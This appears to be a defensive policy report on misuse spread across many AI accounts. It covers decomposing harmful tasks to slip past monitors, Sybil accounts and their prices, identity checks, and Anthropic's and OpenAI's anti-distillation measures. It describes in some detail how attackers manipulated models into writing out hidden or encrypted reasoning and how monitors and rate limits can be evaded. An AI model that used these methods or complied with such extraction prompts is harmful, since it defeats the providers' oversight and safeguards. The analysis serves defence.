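The 1% cap is a choice. In one of the paper's traffic mixes, only about 6,100 of every 10 million honest requests match a piece of a harmful task. Blocking a quarter of these would refuse about 1,550 requests, or 0.016% of the total. Sun and colleagues warn that counting this way can understate the harm a defence does to honest users, and the refusals would fall repeatedly on the same specialists. A company might accept these refusals to prevent a biological attack, but probably not to prevent another piece of ordinary malware. It would also need something close to the researchers' exact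 list of pieces, which no company has for harmful tasks it hasn't thought of.

Programming suits this kind of study because a computer can test whether each piece works. The results may not carry over to chemistry or biology, where an answer can be partly useful and an attacker may not know whether it is correct. The success rates also cover only tasks that the attacker's model had already split and reassembled successfully. Of the 491 tasks the researchers screened, 47% failed with no monitor in place because the code didn't work. The commercial service tested was a DeepSeek model, on a single day in July 2026, so other services might refuse more of the pieces.

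### Are accounts really unlinkable?

The theory is about an attacker whose accounts share nothing the service can detect. Many real attackers are less careful and reuse payment cards, devices or wording, and a company that notices can treat the accounts as linked.

The people who attacked the clustering monitor for Brown and colleagues used 1,159 user names but carelessly repeated variants of the same attack. The monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up across conversations, even when they changed names. These were long hacking attempts, which leave many traces, and the surrounding traffic was ordinary coding and web chat. A task that takes four requests, each of which other people also send, gives a monitor much less to detect.

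Distillation offers more evidence because it involves many requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* describes a test in which 50 colluding accounts replace honest ones in a week of real chat logs. Each sends as many queries as a typical honest account. The monitor can read every query but has no information linking the accounts, and it may raise a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks. A detection counts only if the monitor raises an alarm when the colluders are present and stays silent on the same week without them.

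This test is easier than monitoring a large service in one respect, because colluders make up between 14% and 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 colluders would make up 0.05%. A method that fails this test is therefore very unlikely to work on a large service, and it could still fail on one after passing.

In other ways, real services have less information than the ideal defender in the theory, which sees all of the attacker's requests even if it can't tell which ones belong together. A real attacker can send some requests to other companies or to a model on their own computer. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026), a paper on obtaining harmful capabilities through safety-trained models, recommends that anyone testing a monitor state which requests the monitor can combine and try to evade it from several accounts and providers.

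### Where a rate limit fits

In the retry formula, a rate limit would restrict R, the number of attempts at each piece. How much the limit helps depends on how well the service can already tell honest users from attackers. The table applies the formula with 1% of matched benign requests blocked. Its results columns show, in order, honest users who all return through recognisable accounts (d = 0.8%), the median of the random arrangements (d = 5.1%), and the example with one honest request per piece (d = 25%).

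| Attempts allowed per piece | Recognisable accounts | Median random arrangement | One honest request per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 96% |
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 75% | 96% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 92% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

Cutting the attacker from sixteen attempts to one stops almost every attack that would otherwise succeed when honest users are easy to recognise, but lowers attack success by less than four percentage points when they aren't. Limiting retries therefore helps much only if the monitor can already tell honest users from attackers.

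Ordinary rate limits don't keep R near these numbers, because an account that can send thousands of requests a minute can retry a piece thousands of times. A limit on refusals would be tighter, but the attacker can continue from another account, so R depends on the limit across all of the attacker's accounts together.

A cap would hinder learning more than it would hinder the attack itself. Under the paper's statistical bound, an attacker choosing among 20 approaches would need about 334 tries of each, or nearly 6,700 in total, to be 95% sure of knowing every success rate to within ten percentage points. The learners in the experiment needed fewer, but they still trained on 2,048 decisions before the final test, which is hundreds of times more requests than a four-piece task requires. Once the attacker has learned what works, however, they may be able to use that knowledge for many tasks.

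Limiting a person's total requests doesn't necessarily require the service to know which requests are theirs. *STAR* (2026) describes an anonymous rate limiter that runs in a protected part of a computer's processor. Each registered user can authenticate at most K times in a given period, and the service can't link one visit to another. An attacker who has registered N times can therefore authenticate at most

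K × N

times in that period. If each authentication allows one request and K is 10 a day, a single registration gives an attacker with a four-piece task six spare attempts on the first day. A hundred registrations give 996.

The cap on retries is therefore only as strong as the limit on N. A service can keep N small by making registration expensive, although *Identity Amortization* (2026) warns that attackers who share resources among accounts may not pay the full price for each one.

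## Can making new accounts costly restore the protection?

In a "Sybil attack", one actor poses as many. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* studies networks in which strangers' computers store files or do work for one another. Such networks often give the same job to several machines in case one of the owners is dishonest, but this precaution fails if one person secretly runs them all.

Douceur reasoned that there are only three ways to find out whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different participants: ask a trusted authority, test them, or ask existing members. A test works only if it demands more than one participant could do alone, but an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. Vouching is even weaker, because if three members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can admit any number of false ones.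 Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

An AI company is better placed than such a network, because it decides who gets an account. But it gets most of its evidence of identity from phone companies, banks and governments. Douceur warned that a system that relies on someone else's identifiers can lose its protection when something apparently unrelated changes. If phone companies start selling numbers for a few cents, every service that checks phone numbers becomes easier to cheat.

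### What an account costs

Many online platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a phone. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks the daily price of this service for over 500 platforms, and its *Methodology* lists OpenAI among them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a verification in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK.

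Ready-made accounts cost more. The security company eSentire found an advertisement for shared use of a ChatGPT Plus account at $6.99 a month. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of sites that sell accounts, lists new accounts on X (formerly Twitter) at $9 and older ones at $20. The nearest published price for a real person's identity may come from Qian's (2026) article on China's grey market for AI access, which reports that traders sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

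The table applies these prices to the earlier example of 13 million requests in 30 days, with a cap of 100 requests per account per day. That campaign needs about 4,333 accounts, and its requests cost $130,000 at one cent each. The last column assumes that an attacker makes four requests, each from a new account.

| What the attacker buys | Price | 4,333 accounts | Added to the cost of the requests | Four accounts |
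|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone verification | $0.10 | $433 | 0.3% | $0.40 |
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $1,127 | 0.9% | $1.04 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $21,362 | 16% | $19.72 |
| Shared account for a month | $6.99 | $30,288 | 23% | $27.96 |
| Older account | $20 | $86,660 | 67% | $80 |
| Another person's identity | $30 | $129,990 | 100% | $120 |

These figures are rough because most of the prices are for other kinds of account, an AI account may also need an email address and a payment card, and some sellers are frauds. But the differences are large enough to hold even if the figures are well off. A phone check at American prices hardly adds to the campaign's cost, while a $30 account costs as much as the 3,000 requests it makes in 30 days.

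The price of an account has more effect if the company also finds fake accounts quickly. An account that costs P and lasts L days at r requests a day adds P/(rL) to the cost of each request. If the company closes every fake account after one day, $30 accounts add 30 cents per request, or $3.9 million in all, while 26-cent accounts add only about $34,000.

No price in the table would deter someone who needs four answers, each from a separate account, to carry out a serious attack. Raising the total to $10,000 would mean charging $2,500 per account, which few honest customers would pay.

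Free credit can even make new accounts profitable to create. Qian reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit. Each account yields a $4.74 profit after a 26-cent phone check. The credit from 4,333 accounts would pay for a sixth of the campaign's requests. Okta, which sells sign-in software, found a reseller that pools cloud accounts with $100 of free credit each and offers access to Claude at 5–15% of the official price. Withholding free credit until customers pass stronger checks is probably the cheapest improvement an AI company can make.

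### Phones, payment cards and devices

Companies can make phone checks harder to pass by rejecting suspicious numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data that reveals their origin, while those on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's. If a seller gives no refunds, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time costs an average of $1.24 per verified account.

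Phone verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because of expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. An attacker can avoid these prices by using a number from the cheapest country the service accepts. A service could require the phone number, card and billing address to match, but sellers can supply matching sets. Governments can also act against the sellers. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but sellers based in Russia kept selling other countries' numbers.

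A payment card is evidence that a bank has already checked the customer. If the card is stolen, that evidence is misleading, and the attacker pays nothing for the account or the requests. A distillation campaign could be over before the cardholder notices.

Device and payment linking means grouping accounts that share a card, device or internet address and applying one limit to the whole group. To avoid sharing a limit, an attacker then needs a different card, device and address for every account. Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at an AI video company from 251 internet addresses, about 418 per address. A simple velocity rule on addresses would have caught most of them. More careful attackers use residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary household connections, and blocking those addresses risks blocking the households too. Linking can also group unrelated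 people, since students who share a university computer may look like one person with many accounts.

Resale prices could show how well such checks work. www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (2026) reports that prices for ChatGPT subscriptions on Russia's grey market rose several-fold after OpenAI began to detect suspicious sessions, devices and locations more often. The claim comes from a single Telegram channel, so the evidence is weak. An AI company could collect better evidence by regularly checking the resale prices of its own accounts.

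Okta recommends requiring new users to sign up with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's device that replaces a password. The company says it has not yet seen passkeys in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. But Okta sells passkey support, and attackers have little reason to learn to use passkeys while so many services accept an email address. Some passkeys are also software that a password manager copies between devices, so a passkey doesn't necessarily represent a separate device, let alone a separate person.

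### Waiting periods, deposits and puzzles

Low quotas for new accounts raise the number of accounts a campaign needs. At ten requests a day for the first month, the 13 million requests take 43,333 accounts, which cost about $11,000 with American phone codes and $214,000 with Japanese ones. This quota would be very restrictive for honest newcomers, and the four-request task would still fit into the first day.

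Attackers can also wait. DomainTools describes sellers who leave accounts idle for months so that the accounts look trustworthy. An old X account costs $11 more than a new one, which suggests that waiting is cheap, presumably because thousands of accounts can age at once. It would be better to raise a quota after a record of normal, paid use than after a fixed period. DomainTools also advises companies to flag accounts that stay idle for a long time and then suddenly send requests in bulk.

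A company could ask for a refundable deposit and keep it if it closes the account for abuse. The expected cost to an attacker is the deposit multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With a $50 deposit and an 80% chance of getting caught, each distillation account costs an extra $40, or about $173,000 for 4,333 accounts. If an attacker who makes four requests has a 1% chance of getting caught, the extra cost is 50 cents per account. Honest customers get the money back, but they must be able to afford the deposit. The company would also profit from wrongful closures unless it gave the forfeited deposits to someone else.

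Proof of work requires the newcomer to use computing time. In Douceur's version, the service sends a random number. The newcomer must find other values to combine with it so that a hash function's output ends in a set number of zero bits. A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the newcomer can only guess. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work, but the service can still check the answer in one step.

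Computational puzzles cost attackers too little to deter a large campaign. If each new account requires a one-minute puzzle, one computer can open 4,333 accounts in about three days. Requiring a one-second puzzle for every request would use about 3,600 hours of computing over the whole campaign, which costs $180 at five cents an hour. Making the puzzle 100 times harder would raise that to $18,000, but honest users would wait at least 100 seconds for each answer, and longer on an old phone. Douceur also proved that an attacker can create unlimited identities by solving puzzles one after another, unless everyone has to solve them at the same time. An AI service can't require that because new customers join every minute.

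### What an identity check adds

Checking identity documents raises the price of an account. It also shows the company which accounts belong to the same person, so it can combine their histories and look for related requests. If everyone had only one account, an exact ledger of what each request supplies, like the one Sun and colleagues tested, would stop anyone misusing the model alone while refusing very few honest users.

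No real monitor keeps such exact records, and the attacker can still recruit three other people or send some of the requests to another company. Even so, this approach is much more promising than a higher price alone, especially for tasks that take few requests.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic asks for verification when someone uses certain capabilities or when its routine integrity checks require it, so most of an attacker's accounts might never face it.

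OpenAI verifies organisations that want its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported, when the company was preparing the scheme, that verification would require a government ID and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, one person could verify about four organisations a year. This strictly limits identities, but a verified organisation may have a large quota, and a distiller might need only a few such organisations. Identity checks therefore do little against distillation unless the company also caps how much each verified customer can collect.

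### Vetted access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak Access, gives security professionals capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes the checks on individuals, which include a government ID. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they plan to do, and approval is not automatic. The company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

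For biology, a provider could vet institutions and let them vouch for their staff. People who handle dangerous pathogens normally have an employer and a laboratory that can confirm what they do, whereas security researchers often work alone. Douceur's warning about vouching would still apply if an attacker gained control of an institution's account.

Vetted access protects only what the ordinary service refuses to provide. The service does provide the pieces of a decomposed task, so the attacker doesn't need to apply. A company could also require verification for the rarest piece of a harmful task. If only two honest users want that piece, as in the earlier example, they would spend a few minutes verifying themselves and get the answer instead of a refusal. The company would have to know that the piece was dangerous. An attacker with a verified account would still get it, but the company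 could then connect the request to that person's other requests.

### Fake documents, borrowed people and resold accounts

According to Qian, every control that American AI companies have added has produced a market for evading it. Forgers use AI to make fake IDs and convincing videos of faces. When these fail, agents recruit real people in poorer countries to complete the identity check. This can seriously harm those people later, because criminals can use their faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts.

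An attacker doesn't need to open an account if someone else will share one. Chinese developers commonly reach Claude through "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward many customers' requests through a pool of accounts. Anthropic receives the requests from the transfer station's address and can't tell which customer sent them. Qian writes that if Anthropic bans an account, the suppliers can set up a new proxy within hours.

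Such pools prevent the provider from building per-person histories, because they mix unrelated customers' requests and can split one customer's requests among several accounts. An attacker's four requests could therefore be hard to link even if the attacker bought no accounts.

The buyer takes risks too. The operator can read and sell every prompt, so a buyer who is planning a crime risks exposure. Some operators also secretly substitute a cheaper model, and a distiller who bought its answers would be copying the wrong model. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services in which a model that one service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real one.

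Attackers who use stolen credentials avoid sign-up checks completely. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Okta's Kirk (2026) examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of valid session tokens for technology and AI services. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip both the password and any second check. The data also included dozens of working API keys. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for someone else's usage.

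Strict sign-up checks make stolen accounts more valuable, so a company that adds them also has to protect existing customers' accounts. Kirk recommends capping the usage of API keys and limiting which internet addresses can use them. Okta suggests replacing permanent keys with short-lived access tokens. These measures limit how much a thief can use a stolen key, but a thief who needs only four answers may get them in a minute.

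### Know-your-customer rules for AI

Banks must verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government extend such rules to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. Ansari compares the providers' role in this proposal to that of banks in anti-money-laundering rules. Heim and others later described four roles for compute providers: keeping systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules.

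The proposal fits model training best. Training a large model requires renting a lot of hardware for a long time, so there are few customers to check and each spends enough to justify the effort. The proposal is less suited to answering requests because, as Ansari notes, AI services receive huge numbers of small ones, many of them from software. If a service with 100 million users checked them all and wrongly rejected 1%, it would turn away a million people.

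A KYC rule for AI services would also have to cover developers who build apps on another company's model, because the model's provider knows the developer but not the people who use the app. The rule could require these developers to identify heavy users or pass on a stable code for each one. That would be a serious burden for a small developer, and a dishonest developer could invent the codes. Ansari also discusses models that anyone can download and run privately, where there may be no provider to check users.

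Intelligence Briefing's *Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End* says that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to verify the identity and nationality of anyone who used its Fable 5 model. A nationality check serves export control more than misuse prevention, since a citizen of an approved country can misuse a model as easily as anyone else.

### Privacy, exclusion and the burden on small users

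People ask AI models about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, so a link between their conversations and a passport is far more sensitive than an ordinary customer record. Anthropic separates the two by having Persona hold the ID images, and says it uses the images only to confirm identity, never to train models. But Anthropic can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, and must hand them over when the law requires it.

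For stronger privacy, an outside authority could check the document and give the service only a pseudonym, the same one each time that person signs up. The service could then link someone's accounts without learning their name. A fully anonymous system like STAR, described earlier, can cap each person's use but prevents the service from linking visits, so the service would lack the shared history that helps against decomposition.

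That shared history is a privacy problem, because the company has to retain something about past requests. It could delete the prompts and keep only a ledger of neutral facts for a fixed period, but even a short ledger can be revealing if it lists questions about a rare disease. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and others on the privacy obstacles to governing compute, and argues that these obstacles are greater when a company monitors individual requests instead of training runs. Refusing verification doesn't guarantee privacy either, since many people who can't pass the checks will turn to proxies that log everything and make no commitments about privacy.

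Document checks exclude some honest people. Anthropic rejects digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and student cards. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions for people it asks for ID. Someone without a passport or driving licence may be unable to get access. A provider could accept confirmation from an employer or university instead, or it could keep its ordinary service open to everyone and check only people who want riskier capabilities or very large quotas. The second option seems better, because most users wouldn't have to prove their identity.

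Researchers and small developers have fewer resources than large companies for dealing with barriers to opening accounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, argues that high prices and regional restrictions already drive academic demand towards them. A 90-day limit on reusing an ID is a minor inconvenience for a firm with many employees, but it could stop a freelance developer from setting up accounts for two clients in the same month. These burdens also weaken security by sending honest customers to resellers, where they help pay for the pool of accounts in which attackers can hide.

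### Slow down, challenge, review, suspend

A company can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching its response to its confidence. It might first slow a suspicious account, then ask the owner to pass a check, then have an analyst review the case, and suspend the account only at the end.

Suppose a rule flags 1,000 accounts, 80 of them malicious. Suspending them all immediately would shut out 920 honest customers. If the company instead asks all 1,000 to verify themselves, and 5% of the honest owners and half of the attackers fail or give up, analysts have 46 honest accounts and 40 malicious ones to review. That is 86 cases instead of 1,000, and nearly half are malicious. The 40 attackers who passed keep their accounts, but the company can hold them to a low quota and watch them more closely.

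Slowing an account works well against suspected distillation. Cutting it from 100 requests a day to ten during a week-long review denies a collector 630 answers and inconveniences an honest customer for only a week. Slowing also reveals less to the attacker than a refusal would. But it comes too late to stop a task that takes only four requests, so a company that fears such a task has to issue the challenge before giving the dangerous answer.

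OpenAI uses a graduated response in its trusted-access programme. Members who don't set up the new passkey return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. DomainTools similarly advises companies to throttle or block sign-ups from known proxy networks, and to require fresh authentication when an account suddenly has a new device, location and recovery email. These changes together often mean someone has stolen the account, so the check protects its owner.

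Some honest people will still fail every step, and they need a way to appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts at its identity check and offers a contact form if they all fail. Owners of banned accounts can log in and ask its safeguards team to investigate. OpenAI lists common reasons for failed organisation checks, such as an expired document or details that don't match, but this helps only people with that kind of problem. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a developer complains of passing the ID check and still being denied access, with no explanation or second attempt, though one complaint can't show how common this is.

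A decision is harder to explain when it is based on someone's behaviour. A company can safely say that a photograph was blurred, but if it says which pattern of requests caused a suspension, attackers will avoid that pattern. It could give the full reason to an independent reviewer and a general one to the customer. It could also restore a small quota during the appeal, which would let a wrongly suspended developer keep working but give a distiller very little. Someone suspected of seeking the last piece of a weapon design would have to wait until the appeal was decided.

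## What have AI companies' own measures achieved?

AI companies have published more figures about adversarial distillation than about any other misuse spread over many requests. The three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows how much their campaigns differed.

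| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Identical patterns, coordinated timing, shared payment methods |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
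| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's product plans |

The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services. One of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

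A single request could look normal, like Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. But variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Counting similar prompts across all accounts can reveal this pattern even if every account stays below its own limit. DeepSeek's accounts also seem to have coordinated their timing to share the load and avoid detection, which gave Anthropic another way to connect them.

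### About four requests per account

OpenAI found a campaign in July 2026 that needed far fewer requests from each account. It targeted the model's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI shows users only a summary of this reasoning and sends the full version encrypted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and manipulated the model into writing it out as plain text, without breaking the encryption.

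The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests of this type from about 4,000 users, an average of four each. Some of these attempts may have failed. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation.

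The accounts stood out because they all carried encrypted reasoning between conversations and asked the model to decode it. Honest users have almost no reason to do this, so a velocity rule could count such requests across the whole service and raise an alarm after a few dozen. But a company can write such a rule only after it has recognised the technique, and this campaign lasted about four weeks.

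OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution.

### What a limit on each account would have done

The accounts in Anthropic's case averaged 670 exchanges each, but the average differed greatly between companies. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it had 600, they averaged nearly 5,700 exchanges each, while the other two companies' accounts averaged about 560. The table shows how long each collection would have taken under a daily cap, assuming that all the accounts worked at once and shared the requests equally.

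| Daily cap per account | DeepSeek and MiniMax (23,400 accounts) | Moonshot (600 accounts) | OpenAI's two-day peak (4,000 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Half a day | 6 days | No delay |
| 100 | 6 days | 57 days | No delay |
| 10 | 56 days | 1.6 years | No delay |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 15.5 years | 4 days instead of 2 |

A cap of 100 a day would have been a real obstacle only to Moonshot, which could have got around it by opening 5,400 more accounts. It would still have finished in six days, and the American phone checks for those accounts, at 26 cents each, would have cost about $1,400.

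Tighter caps would soon affect honest users. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) estimates that a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. A cap of ten a day would stop many people from using the service normally, but would still let DeepSeek and MiniMax finish within two months.

The average in OpenAI's case could also include a few heavy users. If 3,900 of the users sent one request each, the other 100 sent 121 each, and a cap of ten a day would have reduced the total from 16,000 to 5,900. But operators who controlled thousands of accounts could easily have spread the requests more evenly.

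### Making each answer less useful

Both companies have since concentrated on hiding their models' reasoning, because it is such good material for training other models. In an Anthropic test, a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article in the Chinese financial press.

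OpenAI ran a similar experiment on cybersecurity skills. It trained one copy of a model on summaries and another on full reasoning, then trained both a little further with rewards for correct answers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document OpenAI published on 20 November, gives the results. When the copies could think for as long as the test allowed, the one trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 26.2% for the copy trained on summaries. On a second security test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%.

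When the copies could reason only much more briefly, the order on ExploitBench reversed, and the copy trained on summaries beat the one trained on full reasoning, 18.0% to 13.6%. Full reasoning seems to help mainly when the new model can also reason at length. Summaries are still worth stealing, so hiding the full reasoning makes distillation less useful but doesn't stop it.

### Anthropic's limits, charges and bans

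Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods include restricting how customers handle Claude's reasoning, using a classifier to detect attempts to extract it, and penalizing accounts that keep trying.

The restrictions on reasoning close a gap that arises because a developer's software sends the whole conversation back with every new message, including Claude's encrypted reasoning. A user could get Claude to print that reasoning by editing the earlier part of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now checks that nothing before the reasoning has changed. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the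 highest concentration of distillation abuse among new accounts. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

An attacker could get around the first version by buying an older account. On some models, Anthropic has also made reasoning readable only by the account that produced it and accounts linked to that one. This makes it harder for distillers to move their collected conversations to new accounts after a ban. They could put all their accounts in one organisation, which links them automatically, but Anthropic could then count their requests together.

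The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 许. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. As with limits on failed password attempts, the company counts something that honest users seldom do.

Suppose the classifier blocks each extraction attempt with probability b, and the company stops an account after k blocked attempts. Before that happens, the account gets an average of

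k(1 − b)/b

attempts through. With k at 20 and b at 95%, that is about one success. Without the limit, an account that made 700 attempts would get 35. If the classifier blocked only half the attempts, the limit would allow 20 successes, and if it blocked none, the limit would never apply. The limit is therefore only as good as the classifier that triggers it.

Such a limit also needs a short window or an adjustment for request volume. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless coding agent that makes 4,000 requests a day would reach 20 blocked requests in about five days. If the count reset each day, it would typically reach only four.

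Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is under 0.1%. If a blocked request costs as much as a successful one, an attacker pays an average of

c/(1 − b)

for each success, where c is the price of a request. At one cent a request and a 95% chance of blocking, each success costs 20 cents, and 13 million of them cost $2.6 million instead of $130,000. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because the attacker pays for every attempt from any account. A thief with a stolen API key avoids the charge, however, and leaves it to the key's owner.

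Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began an attack. The attackers then have to buy replacements. A network that keeps 20,000 accounts running needs about 670 new ones a day if each lasts a month, and 20,000 a day if each lasts one day. Buying 20,000 accounts a day would cost about $5,200 at 26 cents each, which a large company could afford, or $600,000 at $30 each.

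### OpenAI's mass bans and protected reasoning

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a number that rose sharply over the summer of 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. The company looks for connections in the features of requests and accounts, then removes whole groups at once. This gives the operator less chance to learn from the first few bans and move the work elsewhere.

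The number of bans is a poor measure of success, though, because it can rise either when OpenAI gets better at finding fraudulent accounts or when attackers open more of them. Replacing 10,000 banned accounts a week would cost attackers only $2,600 at the American phone price.

OpenAI's other measures resemble Anthropic's. It used previously successful attacks to train its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning. One classifier checks requests, and another checks the model's output, including data sent to outside tools, because someone could hide stolen reasoning in that data. GPT-6.2 discards its reasoning if a user rewrites an earlier part of the conversation, and older, less protected models can no longer read the reasoning of newer ones.

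The company tested these defences with six AI models acting as attackers. The attackers had only the information available to outside users and could change their approach as they went. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's defences at its release in September with those of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

| What the attack tried to extract | Success against GPT-6 Astra | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
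| Reasoning from earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and its defences changed between the two tests, so the results can't separate their effects. Outside attackers may also find methods that the six models did not. Still, the success rate for earlier questions fell 270-fold, much too large a change to dismiss as noise.

### How much did the limits contribute?

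Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a fall of 90 to 99%. The figure covers Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. Because it measures only reasoning tokens, a distiller who switched from collecting reasoning to collecting ordinary answers could contribute to the fall while still making millions of requests.

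Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning, of which Anthropic detected 90, and now extract 11, of which it detects one. The measured fall would be almost 99%, but the real fall would be 89%. This kind of error is likely because the attackers who get past a new defence are probably the hardest to detect.

Several measures came within weeks of one another. The restriction on new accounts covers those opened since 31 August, and the charges returned on 24 September. Anthropic announced the fall on 12 October but gave no separate figure for the effect of usage limits.

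The amount of reasoning that distillers extract is roughly

accounts × attempts per account × share that succeed × reasoning per success.

A ban reduces the number of accounts and a usage limit reduces the attempts each account can make, but the distillers can offset both by opening new accounts. The classifier and the restrictions on reasoning reduce the share of attempts that succeed, which new accounts don't change. A tenfold cut in attempts per account would explain a 90% fall in successful attempts only if the distillers didn't open ten times as many accounts. A classifier that blocks 90% of attempts would produce the same fall however many accounts they had, unless they made more attempts to compensate.

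OpenAI's tests are further evidence that the changes to reasoning caused most of the fall Anthropic reported. The tests measured how often an attack succeeded, not how many attempts an account could make. The improvement was larger than Anthropic's reported range for one kind of attack and within it for the other.

By February, Anthropic was banning accounts, using classifiers, and checking applicants for education, research and start-up accounts more strictly. Yet American security agencies allege that Moonshot later collected significant data from Claude Fable 5, a model that was new in June. Anthropic's measures may have reduced the collection, but they evidently didn't stop it.

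Limits probably matter more now that most attempts fail. If 54% of attempts succeed, an account capped at 100 attempts a day still gets about 54 successes a day. At 0.2%, one success takes an average of 500 attempts, or five days under the same cap. At that rate, a distiller gets too little from each account to recover the cost of opening it.

Anthropic could measure the limits' contribution directly by applying the tighter limit to a random half of the accounts that the classifier flags and comparing how much reasoning the accounts in each half extract before they are banned. It would have to put linked accounts in the same half so that a network couldn't shift work between the two.

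### What legitimate customers pay

Most customers should pay very little for blocked requests. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer who spends $10,000 a month would pay about $10 for requests that the classifier wrongly blocked. The errors won't be spread evenly, however, and a developer who studies how models reason may trigger the classifier far more often than one who runs a shop's help desk.

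Honest customers may still pay a large share of the charges. If one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the classifier blocks 95% of these and 0.1% of other requests, about half of the blocked requests come from honest customers. OpenAI's November document gives no false positive rate, so its customers can't make this estimate.

The restrictions on reasoning are a greater burden. Many programs replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, or add and remove tools partway through. Under Anthropic's new rules, these edits produce an error message unless the developer lets the service drop the affected reasoning. Claude then continues without it, which can greatly increase output tokens. If output rose by 20%, a developer who spends $10,000 a month on it would pay $2,000 more.

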